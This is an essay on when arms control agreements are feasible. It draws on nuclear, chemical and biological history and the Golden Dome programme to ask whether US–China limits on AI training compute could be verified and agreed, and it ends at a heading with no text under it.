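# When arms control agreements are feasible, and whether limits on AI training compute could be

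## What arms control is and what a compute limit would restrict

Arms control is agreement between potential enemies to restrict the development, production, number or use of weapons, or of what is needed to make them. The modern idea dates from around 1960, when American strategists wanted to make nuclear war with the Soviet Union less likely without waiting for the two countries' hostility to end. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the best-known statement of it in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In a passage that Michael Krepon reprints in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), they describe the military relation between potential enemies as a mix of conflict and common interest. Both sides have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the cost and risk of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway.

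This claim was contentious. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, recalls that in late-1950s America, talk of shared interests with Moscow could be taken for softness on Communism. Arms control in this sense also does not have to mean fewer arms. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, favoured measures that would make each side's retaliatory forces more secure, so that neither felt pressure to strike first.

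Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* describes agreements that apply at different stages in the life of a weapon. Non-proliferation agreements, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, try to stop the underlying technology from spreading. Bans, such as the one on anti-personnel land mines, forbid the weapon but not the technology behind it. Other agreements permit a weapon but limit its quantity, as New START did for American and Russian strategic nuclear arms. Rules of use govern conduct in war. Maritime law at the time of the First World War, for example, required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply at first, but found that a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship.

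Parties to an agreement usually want to know whether the others are complying. Monitoring is gathering information about what another party does, whether by satellite, inspection or espionage. Verification is using that information to judge whether the party is complying. Verification can be difficult even when monitoring is good, since a photograph can show that a building exists without showing what happens inside it. Breakout is rapidly exceeding the agreed limit, secretly or openly, to gain a military or technical lead.

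### Why two states may both arm

Suppose states A and B each choose between restraint and arming, and each ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each cell is A's ranking.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by arming. If B arms, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by arming. So A does better by arming whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. Both arm and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both restrained. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma, and *A Primer on Game Theory* counts arms races among the problems the game captures. Mutual arming is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

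A promise by both sides to show restraint doesn't change the numbers in the table. A still gets 4 instead of 3 by breaking its promise while B keeps its own, and A knows that B has the same incentive. Within a country, a court could fine a cheater enough to remove the gain from cheating. States have no such court above them, so, as Jervis observes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a policy that rewards everyone if others cooperate may bring disaster if they do not.

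In *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, the Harvard international affairs specialist Robert Bowie assumed that the Soviet Union would keep or break agreements according to its own interests. In 1939 and 1940 it had overrun part of Poland and absorbed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, violating nonaggression treaties with all four, but it had kept many other agreements. Bowie concluded that an arms agreement would be reliable if compliance served Soviet interests better than evasion did.

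Repetition is one way this can happen. Suppose that A and B make the choice in the table again every month, and that B goes back to arming as soon as it discovers A cheating. A gets 3 a month by complying. If it cheats, it gets 4 a month until B finds out and 2 a month afterwards. Over a year, A gets 36 by complying, 28 if B discovers the cheating after two months (two months at 4, ten at 2), and 40 if the cheating goes unnoticed for eight months. The break-even point is six months. These numbers are invented, and ranks can't strictly be added, but the example shows why B's ability to detect cheating matters so much. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) also includes the ability to tell cooperation from defection in its account of when states cooperate. The reasoning fails if two months of cheating would put A so far ahead that nothing B did later could matter, because A would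 then have no punishment to fear.

The table assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming, but governments may negotiate for other reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three goals, disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that policymakers have pursued several of them at once, as the Nixon administration did when it negotiated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A state that seeks advantage may sign because the limit would constrain its rival more.

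### What training compute is

A large AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a passage of text into an output. The weights may number in the hundreds of billions, and they start out random. The training program feeds the model some text, has it predict the next fragment (a word or part of a word), measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Later stages use the same kind of arithmetic to refine the model with worked examples or by rewarding successful answers. Engineers do not write the resulting behaviour by hand, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, stress that nobody can yet reliably determine it by inspecting the weights.

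A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step by a computer, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A common rule of thumb allows six FLOP per weight for each fragment of text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion fragments then takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For comparison, Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model.

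Anyone checking a compute limit has to distinguish total operations, measured in FLOP, from speed, measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a specialised processor for training and running AI models, can in theory do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At the practical rate, a thousand H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, and a hundred reach the same total in under ten months, in a much smaller building.

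A compute limit counts arithmetic, even though software is what makes one AI system more dangerous than another, mostly because software is so hard to inspect. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one from outside, and that a state could update its software as soon as inspectors had left. AI chips, by contrast, are physical objects. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, which need buildings, electricity and cooling, and very few firms can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

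The same paper reports a count by the research organisation Epoch AI that gives some idea of what outsiders can already learn. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Locating the chips is harder. Epoch's search, which covered only large, visible data centres, located about 15 per cent of the chips.

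Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Better methods keep raising the algorithmic efficiency of training, which is the capability that a given amount of compute produces. Lamberth and Scharre cite one measurement in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If that pace held elsewhere, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 6 × 10²³ in three years, and a fixed cap would allow steadily better models. A cap on training also does little about models that already exist. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, and a finished model is a file that people can copy. Meta's LLaMA leaked onto the message board 4chan despite the company's attempts to restrict access.

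Arms control treaties have used proxies before. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missiles, though the real worry was the nuclear warheads on them, because a rule that applied only to nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to verify. As a result, the treaties also limited some conventional missiles. A compute limit would probably have larger side effects of this kind. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity, and a big training run may have nothing to do with the military.

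### The reference case

Under the kind of agreement considered here, the United States and China would not allow any single training run above a fixed number of FLOP, called a compute threshold, and each would declare its AI chips to the other. No such agreement exists. The closest draft, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much broader. It would also restrict research, gather chips into monitored facilities, and aim to bring in every country. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it is missing.

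There is no agreement on how high the cap should be. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only four name a prohibited level of training compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. This thousandfold difference changes how large an operation a cheat would have to hide. At the practical H100 speed given above, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need a thousand chips for a month, while one of 10²⁷ FLOP would need a million chips for a month or a hundred thousand for most of a year.

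A limit on training compute fits Bowie's definition of arms control, which covers agreements to regulate military "capability or potential", even though a training run is not a weapon. It does not fall neatly under any one of the usual types of arms control. Like New START, it sets a numerical limit, but the limit applies to the size of an activity, and any training run above that size is banned outright.

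In the payoff table, "arming" now means training past the cap. A government could do this by training on chips it left off its declaration, by running a forbidden job on declared chips and describing it as something else, or by renouncing the cap and racing.

### Two conditions and a longer list

Two conditions are supposed to make an agreement like this possible. One is that neither side expects a defence, meaning anything that works without the rival's cooperation, to protect it from the limited weapon. In the table, if A expects to have a shield, mutual arming is worth more than 2 to A, because A's weapons threaten B while B's do not threaten A. If that outcome is worth more than 3, A prefers the arms race to the agreement and will not sign, however thorough the inspections. Bowie allowed in 1960 that a technical breakthrough might reduce one side's vulnerability enough to end the nuclear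 stalemate. He also thought that both governments, weighing that chance against the dangers of an unrestricted race, could readily decide that stability served them better.

A defence can also make signing less dangerous, because it raises the payoff of 1 that a state gets when it restrains itself and its rival cheats. The Hague Convention of 1907, for example, prohibited the bombardment of "undefended" cities from the air, but its drafters failed to foresee how weak air defences would be against bombing raids. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states might have controlled bombing more effectively if the balance between bombers and defences had been different. So even before looking at the nuclear record, it is not obvious that an agreement requires the absence of a defence.

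The other condition is that each side is confident of detecting violations in time to respond. The monthly sum above gives the basic reason. Bowie asked, among other things, how likely a party is to evade the limits without prompt detection, how far the evasion would upset the military balance, and how quickly the victim could restore it. The answers have to be weighed together, because if both sides keep large forces, a small violation gains the cheat very little and the agreement can survive mediocre inspection.

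Lamberth and Scharre begin with how badly the parties want the weapon, which neither condition covers. They argue that an agreement's chances depend on its desirability and its feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, meaning the suffering, indiscriminate harm or instability it causes. Most states have given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their far more horrible nuclear arsenals because they find them much more useful. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an earlier and longer version of the argument, builds on lists of factors by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who agree that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important factor.

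Feasibility, in Lamberth and Scharre's account, comes down to these questions:

- Is the line clear? Complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances.
- Can states comply even if they want to? British and German restraint over bombing cities collapsed after German aircraft strayed off target and hit central London in August 1940.
- Can each side verify what the others do? Formal inspection is one way. Under the SALT I and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties, the superpowers relied on their own intelligence.
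- How many states have to take part? Fewer is better, and Cold War agreements often needed only two.

The reference case does fairly well on some of these. A FLOP limit is a clear line, at least on paper, and only two governments have to sign. Scher and colleagues doubt that two would be enough for long. Without global enforcement, they expect the next closest country to catch up, probably within a couple of years. Military value is more worrying. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control has mostly succeeded with weapons that were not especially valuable, and note that many militaries regard AI as a "game-changing" technology. Even if two governments had no defence against advanced AI and trusted their ability to detect cheating, they could still refuse a cap because each expected to win the race.

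## Judging whether either side expects a defence to work

The case for the defence condition comes from the nuclear rivalry of the 1960s. A state that expects to defend itself against a weapon has little reason to bargain over how many its rival owns. The rival sees the defence being built and responds with more or better weapons, so that enough will still get through. But if neither government thinks a defence can work, extra weapons protect nobody, and agreed limits are the main way left to reduce the danger and the cost.

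In *No Losers*, Perkovich quotes a secret letter from January 1967 in which President Lyndon Johnson made a large part of this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Johnson wrote that Congress and the public were pressing him to deploy defences and to greatly improve the American ability to penetrate any Soviet ones. He wrote that if he gave in, Moscow would feel compelled to follow, and both countries would incur "colossal costs" without making their people much safer.

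### Why a shield can count as an offensive weapon

The security dilemma is that the steps one state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. Jervis argued in a 1978 article that its severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. By one of his measures, defence has the advantage if a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with less than a dollar of defence. Two states that only want to be safe can then both be safe. A border fortress is the classic example, since it can stop an army but can't be used to invade.

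On this account, good defences should make arms control easier, which seems to be the opposite of the condition. The difference comes from how nuclear states protect themselves. Nobody could stop a missile attack, so each superpower relied on enough of its missiles surviving one to destroy the attacker in return. Missiles on hidden submarines therefore protected a state as a fortress would. A shield over one side's cities threatened to stop the other side's retaliation, its only protection. *The Purposes of Arms Control* explains that nuclear strategists therefore came to class effective missile defences, along with fast, accurate missiles, as "offensive" or "destabilizing".

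The political scientist Charles Glaser took the reasoning further in *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984). If both superpowers had perfect shields, the first to find a way to deliver ten warheads would gain an enormous advantage, whereas ten extra warheads mean almost nothing when thousands can already get through. Both governments would have to worry constantly about small improvements in the other's weapons, and Glaser doubted that this would be safer than mutual vulnerability.

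Some critics of offence-defence theory argue that weapons don't sort neatly into offensive and defensive types, or that governments can't tell which type a rival is building, or that governments choose their policies on other grounds. Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann tried to meet part of this criticism in 1998 by defining the balance as what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory, divided by what the defender has spent on its own. This ratio depends on geography and the size of the forces as well as on technology, so nobody can calculate it from a single weapon alone. Missile defence is one of the easier cases to put into numbers.

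### How many interceptors a shield needs

Suppose a rival can launch 1,000 warheads, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. A warhead then has a 0.3 chance of surviving one shot, a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of surviving two, and so on.

| Shots at each warhead | Interceptors needed | Warheads expected to get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 |
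| 2 | 2,000 | 90 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 27 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 8 |

Eight warheads on eight cities could kill millions of people, so a government might well want at least the four shots per warhead in the last row. To maintain that ratio, it has to buy four more interceptors each time the rival adds a warhead. If the rival doubles its force to 2,000 warheads and the defender buys nothing, there are only two shots per warhead and 180 warheads get through. The defender does better if its interceptors are 90 per cent reliable, because two shots per warhead then let only ten out of 1,000 through.

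These assumptions overstate how well the defence would work. A rival can add decoys such as light balloons, which in space travel along the same path as heavy warheads. If each of the 1,000 warheads comes with four decoys that the defender can't distinguish from it, 4,000 interceptors face 5,000 objects and about 440 warheads get through. It is also doubtful that interceptors would fail independently, because they may all rely on the same radars and software. If a common fault has a one-in-twenty chance of disabling every interceptor, the chance that all 1,000 warheads arrive is also one in twenty, however many interceptors the defender has bought.

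Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, made this kind of calculation a policy test in a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985. He required a new defence to be survivable, since a vulnerable one would invite attack, and cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding defence must cost less than the extra offence needed to overcome it. In the example, four interceptors and any extra sensors they need must cost less than one warhead and its share of a missile. Otherwise, Nitze warned, the defence would encourage the other side to build more weapons.

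The test considers the cost of each additional unit of defence, not the total cost. A shield that needs expensive radars and satellites could still pass if further interceptors were cheap. Even if a shield failed the test, it could be worth buying against a poorer enemy. The United States can afford to spend many dollars for each dollar that North Korea spends on missiles, but it can't sustain that ratio against China.

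A small missile defence that is nearly useless against a surprise attack could be quite effective against retaliation, if its owner strikes first. Suppose a country has 400 interceptors, each with a 70% chance of stopping a warhead. Against a full attack by 1,000 warheads they stop 280, and 720 get through. But if the country first destroys 900 of its rival's warheads on the ground, it can fire four interceptors at each of the remaining 100, and about one gets through. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, says China probably fears that American interceptors might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. Against North Korea's small force, he thinks the same defence might be stabilising, because it could discourage an attack.

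### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, argued that the United States would respond to a Soviet missile defence by building more offensive missiles, so both countries should limit anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs). Kosygin, whose government was already building a system around Moscow, rejected the idea. McNamara later recalled him insisting that defence was moral and offence immoral. That September McNamara announced a thin American ABM system, officially to defend against China. The Soviet Union agreed to talks in June 1968, but its invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 under Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon.

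*The Purposes of Arms Control*, by the historian John Maurer, describes how Nixon's officials disagreed about ABMs. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviet one. They wanted to build Safeguard, an ABM system with a dozen sites across the country. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted an early agreement to ban ABMs. Congress then took much of the choice away from them. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over Safeguard's first phase, and the vice president broke the tie in its favour.

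Laird and Packard concluded that they wouldn't get their twelve sites soon, and began to favour a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to as many sites as Congress would fund for the United States. In April 1970 the United States proposed at most one or two sites each. Moscow immediately accepted low limits in principle. Laird and Packard soon regretted the offer, because Congress seemed willing to pay for more sites if they protected missile silos. American negotiators spent much of 1971 asking for four sites to the Soviet Union's one, then two to one, before Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger settled for equal numbers.

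Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Each country promised not to build a defence of its whole territory. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. It had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its "supreme interests".

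A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, while the United States kept the one protecting a missile field at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and shut it down within months of completing it. At the 70 per cent reliability used above, 100 interceptors would stop 70 warheads out of 1,000, so the treaty left each side's ability to retaliate almost intact.

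The two leaders also signed an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. This agreement and the ABM Treaty are together known as SALT I. The American delegation formally stated that if the two countries didn't agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years, the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty. The two countries missed the deadline, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

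Both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads in the decade after the treaty, which complicates the simple version of the argument. The interim agreement limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries went on fitting several warheads to each missile. American officials had justified multiple warheads partly as a way to saturate Soviet defences, but the build-up continued after the treaty removed that justification. The lack of missile defences may have made limits possible without making the two governments want tight ones.

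### If defences were hopeless, why ban them?

Neither government was certain that ABMs would never work. If both had been, a ban would have been pointless. Building missiles takes years, so a government has to prepare for the defence its rival might have by the time its own missiles are ready. War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* argues the same about today's programme. Adversaries react to what they think a defence might become, and a huge budget and an ambitious goal are enough to alarm them even if the hardware is poor.

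This caution can be expensive. Britain's few missile submarines had to be able to hit Moscow, which was defended by the Soviet Union's one permitted ABM site. During the 1970s Britain secretly developed Chevaline, an upgrade that added decoys and hardened warheads to its Polaris missiles, for about £1 billion. It did so even though the treaty limited the Moscow system to 100 interceptors. Without the treaty, Britain would have had to plan against an unknown number.

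The ban also gave each government political cover. Johnson wanted to avoid the expense of an ABM race, but according to Maurer he feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone. An agreement with Moscow would have solved that problem even if he had thought ABMs worthless.

A harder objection is that Moscow may have signed because it feared that American defences *would* work. The timing gives this some support. Kosygin dismissed limits in 1967, before the United States had decided to deploy anything. On 27 June 1968, three days after the Senate voted for the American system, the Soviet foreign minister announced that Moscow was ready to talk. Moscow accepted low limits in 1970, after Congress had funded the start of Safeguard. American officials who favoured ABMs concluded from this that a defence programme is a good bargaining chip.

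But three days is very little time for a government to reverse its policy, so Soviet leaders had probably decided before the vote. They also had other reasons to sign: the Soviet Union was catching up in long-range missiles, and its defence system around Moscow would have struggled against multiple warheads. Soviet records remain thin, as Maurer notes, and the question may stay open. Most likely, Soviet leaders doubted their own defence and worried about the American one, which gave them a strong motive to sign.

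On the American side, Laird and Packard expected defences to work *later*. Maurer shows that they and their allies got treaty terms that suited this expectation. The treaty did not restrict research short of testing, allowed some testing of permitted types, and contained the withdrawal clause, which Soviet negotiators had called unnecessary. Officials who thought ABMs inherently dangerous had wanted to ban them completely, partly because a complete ban would have been easier to verify. Their opponents accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that American testing could continue. They saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defences until American technology and politics were ready.

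So neither side in 1972 seems to have expected to have an effective defence soon, but it isn't true that neither expected one to work. The treaty then helped to keep that expectation in place, so it is partly a cause of the condition that is supposed to explain it.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative, which the press called Star Wars, explored lasers and interceptors in space. His administration soon argued that the ABM Treaty allowed tests of such "exotic" technologies. Many of the treaty's supporters rejected that reading.

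Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear forces and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return he wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to confine work on space defences to the laboratory. The two men even discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. Reagan would not accept the laboratory restriction, and they left without an agreement.

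Reykjavik is the best case for the condition. Reagan hoped for a missile shield that Gorbachev feared, and this disagreement alone blocked cuts that both said they wanted. But in February 1987 Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on space defences as part of a deal on intermediate-range missiles. That December the two leaders signed a treaty eliminating those missiles, even though Reagan had not given up his space defence programme.

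Soviet scientists had been telling Gorbachev that the Soviet Union could defeat a space shield far more cheaply than the United States could build one. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, publicly compared the shield to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940. Gorbachev also badly wanted relief from military spending and better relations with the West, so the scientists' advice can't be the whole explanation. But the American programme had changed much less than the Soviet view of it. The beliefs that matter for an agreement are the governments' own, including what each thinks it could do in response.

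### Withdrawal in 2002

By the late 1990s many American conservatives thought that interceptors were ready for serious testing, and smaller states such as North Korea had begun to develop long-range missiles. The Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the ABM Treaty, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. According to Perkovich, Russia was complying at the time, although the Soviet Union had earlier broken the treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk. Perkovich attributes the US decision to worry about "rogue" states and to an attachment to the idea of a world in which defence dominates.

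Limits on offensive weapons survived the American withdrawal. Russia declared itself free of START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force. Yet Bush and President Vladimir Putin had signed a new treaty on deployed warheads three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, and New START set lower limits in 2010. The American shield was small, and still is. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* puts it at 44 long-range interceptors, in Alaska and California. If each were fired at a different warhead and 70 per cent succeeded, they would stop about 31 of the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed Russia. Moscow complained about the system for years but could tolerate it.

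The reaction came more slowly, in the design of new weapons. In 2018 Putin presented several that he described as answers to the American withdrawal and the defences that followed. War on the Rocks lists a heavy missile able to attack from the south, a manoeuvring glider, a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Putin had a strong incentive to blame Washington for weapons he may have wanted anyway. China is also building many more missiles, but Perkovich says its reasons include fear of a pre-emptive American strike, whether nuclear, conventional or cyber. It's hard to say how much of either build-up the American defences caused.

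### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a defence against every kind of missile attack, including those by Russia and China. The resulting programme, Golden Dome, will start with a much more limited defence. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports a September speech by General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme. The first stage, due in 2028, will connect existing systems to protect against an attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The second, due by 2035, depends on new technology such as directed-energy weapons. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027.

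Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which had little information from the Pentagon, estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that matched Trump's order. The Atlantic Council quotes the CBO as finding that even that system could not "fully counter a large attack" by Russia or China.

The CBO's figures also allow a rough version of Nitze's sum. Space-based interceptors must catch a missile in the few minutes while its engines burn, and because the satellites orbit the Earth, only a few are close enough at any moment. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, engaging ten missiles launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites. Because each satellite lasts only five years, maintaining this system for 20 years would cost about $720 billion, or $72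 billion per missile engaged. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated the cost of replacing its own 400 deployed land-based missiles at about $141 billion, silos included, or roughly $350 million per deployed missile. On these figures, the defender pays about 200 times as much per missile as the attacker.

This comparison is crude because development costs would not double with the size of the constellation, the satellites could engage another ten missiles launched later, and an early hit destroys every warhead a missile carries. Even so, the interceptors would have to become vastly cheaper to pass the test. Guetlein accepts this logic. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports him telling senators that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats cannot work over the long term. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* quotes him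 as saying of the space-based layer that "if we cannot do it affordably, we will not go into production".

Nitze's other requirement, survivability, looks no easier to meet. Interceptors in low orbit pass over Russia and China many times a day, and both countries have tested ground-launched weapons that can destroy satellites. Common Dreams' *Accusing China of Weapon Test, Trump Pentagon Marks Outer Space* relays a November 2026 Reuters report that China had recently tested a weapon able to attack one satellite from orbit.

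Money is the more immediate problem. The administration asked for about $17.5 billion for the 2027 fiscal year and put nearly all of it in a separate spending package that needs only Republican votes. On 18 November the Senate majority leader called it an "open question" whether that package could pass, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*, and Democrats take over the Senate in the new year. The Senate Appropriations Committee has instead offered $9.4 billion through the regular budget, which is a deep cut, as Lawrence (2026) says in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. Still, Congress doesn't appear to be giving up on missile defence. The committee offered far more than the $400 million the administration had sought through the regular budget, and it objected that the administration's funding method "threatens" the programme's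 success.

Whether the United States expects a defence to work depends on whether one goes by Trump's order or by the general in charge. The order aims at a shield against everyone, while the general promises something modest by 2028 and more by 2035 if the technology and the price allow. Russia and China have to plan for the shield in the order as well as the one the general promises. New START no longer limits Russian or American forces. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping issued a declaration on 19 November 2026 that promised dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks. China's stated objection to three-way reductions is that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals, which would be an obstacle even without Golden Dome.

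### Cases that point the other way

The nuclear record suggests that defences get in the way of agreement. Other weapons suggest that they can help.

When Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, the troops facing it had no masks, and many died or fled. Within two years both sides had effective masks, and gas became another hazard that slowed and exhausted both armies. Mustard gas injured even soldiers wearing masks because it burns the skin, but it did not win the war either. A government gives up less by renouncing a weapon that its enemy can already defend against. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the relative success of chemical arms control to the weapon's low military value, and that value is low against a prepared army in large part because of protective equipment.

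Fear of retaliation is a rival explanation. Britain, France and the Soviet Union ratified the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war, on the understanding that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. In the Second World War, Germany had nerve agents that the Allies did not know about and were badly prepared for, but it did not use them on the battlefield. Allied protection can't explain that restraint, and one reason for it seems to be that German experts thought the Allies probably had nerve agents too. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. The victims in both cases could neither protect themselves nor reply in kind, so these cases can't show which of the two mattered more. The evidence supports little more than the claim that protection "may have eased" restraint.

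The treaties on chemical weapons show that governments saw no conflict between banning these weapons and protecting against them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 guarantees each party's right to develop protective equipment and provides for help to a party under chemical attack. The ABM Treaty, by contrast, restricted defences against ballistic missiles. The approaches differed because few states relied on gas for their survival, so a better mask did not threaten anyone's deterrent.

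In the case of biological weapons, doubts about usefulness mattered more than defence. Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 with no inspections. His advisers saw germs as slow, unpredictable and liable to spread to the wrong people, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Still, American field trials in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could cover very large areas. A cheap weapon of that power would have been more valuable to poor countries than to the United States, which gave the United States another reason to discourage it. The Soviet Union evidently saw some value in germs, because it secretly expanded its programme despite signing the convention. Defences such as vaccines neither made the agreement possible nor obstructed it. Chyba considers better disease surveillance purely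 stabilising.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is an older example. It gave the United States a ten-to-six advantage over Japan in battleships, and the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Maurer describes this combination as meant to favour defence, because Japan got fewer ships but a strong position in its own waters. This is the situation Jervis had in mind, where limits are easier to accept because each side can still protect itself.

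A defence could protect against cheating when nuclear arsenals are very small. Suppose two states agree to abolish their nuclear weapons and one hides ten warheads. With no defence, the honest state is at the cheat's mercy. With 40 interceptors of the quality assumed above, it can fire four at each warhead and have a better than 90 per cent chance of stopping all ten. Reagan made a similar argument to Gorbachev at Reykjavik, saying that countries had kept their gas masks after they outlawed gas, and that a shield would be the equivalent for a world without missiles.

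The difficulty arises while the reductions are under way. Suppose that each state still has 200 warheads. Forty interceptors would stop only 28 of them in a full attack. But if the state with the interceptors struck first and destroyed 180 of the other's warheads, it could fire two interceptors at each of the remaining 20, and only about two warheads would get through. The defence meant as insurance would then threaten the deterrent that both states still relied on. This matters much less if the remaining weapons are on submarines that nobody can find, or if the two states build their defences together and in step with the reductions. Reagan offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev did not believe him, saying that the United States was unwilling to share even milking machines.

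### The condition that survives

Two states that rely on a weapon to deter each other can agree to limit it if neither expects, during the life of the agreement, to have a defence that would blunt the other's retaliation even after the other has responded with more weapons, decoys or attacks on the defence itself. The agreement can help create this situation by limiting defences too. This condition fits the record better than "neither side expects a defence to work", which is too broad. Under that broader condition, gas masks, vaccines and the small American missile shield would all count against an agreement, yet Russia signed New START despite the shield.

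Even this version of the condition can't be sufficient, because it held through most of the 1970s while both superpowers added thousands of warheads. The words "during the life of the agreement" also matter a great deal, because Laird and Packard could support the ABM Treaty while expecting America to outgrow it. Thirty years later, the United States withdrew under the withdrawal clause that officials like them had insisted on.

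## Setting how likely detection must be

Under the 1972 agreements on missile defences and launchers, neither superpower admitted inspectors. Each relied on its own satellites, radars and listening posts, known as national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's. Some violations could have gone undetected. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a guide written for the American Congress, accepts that no treaty is "100% verifiable". How much undetected cheating a government can tolerate depends on what the cheater would gain, how fast it would gain it and what it would lose if caught.

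### A condition for a deal without inspections

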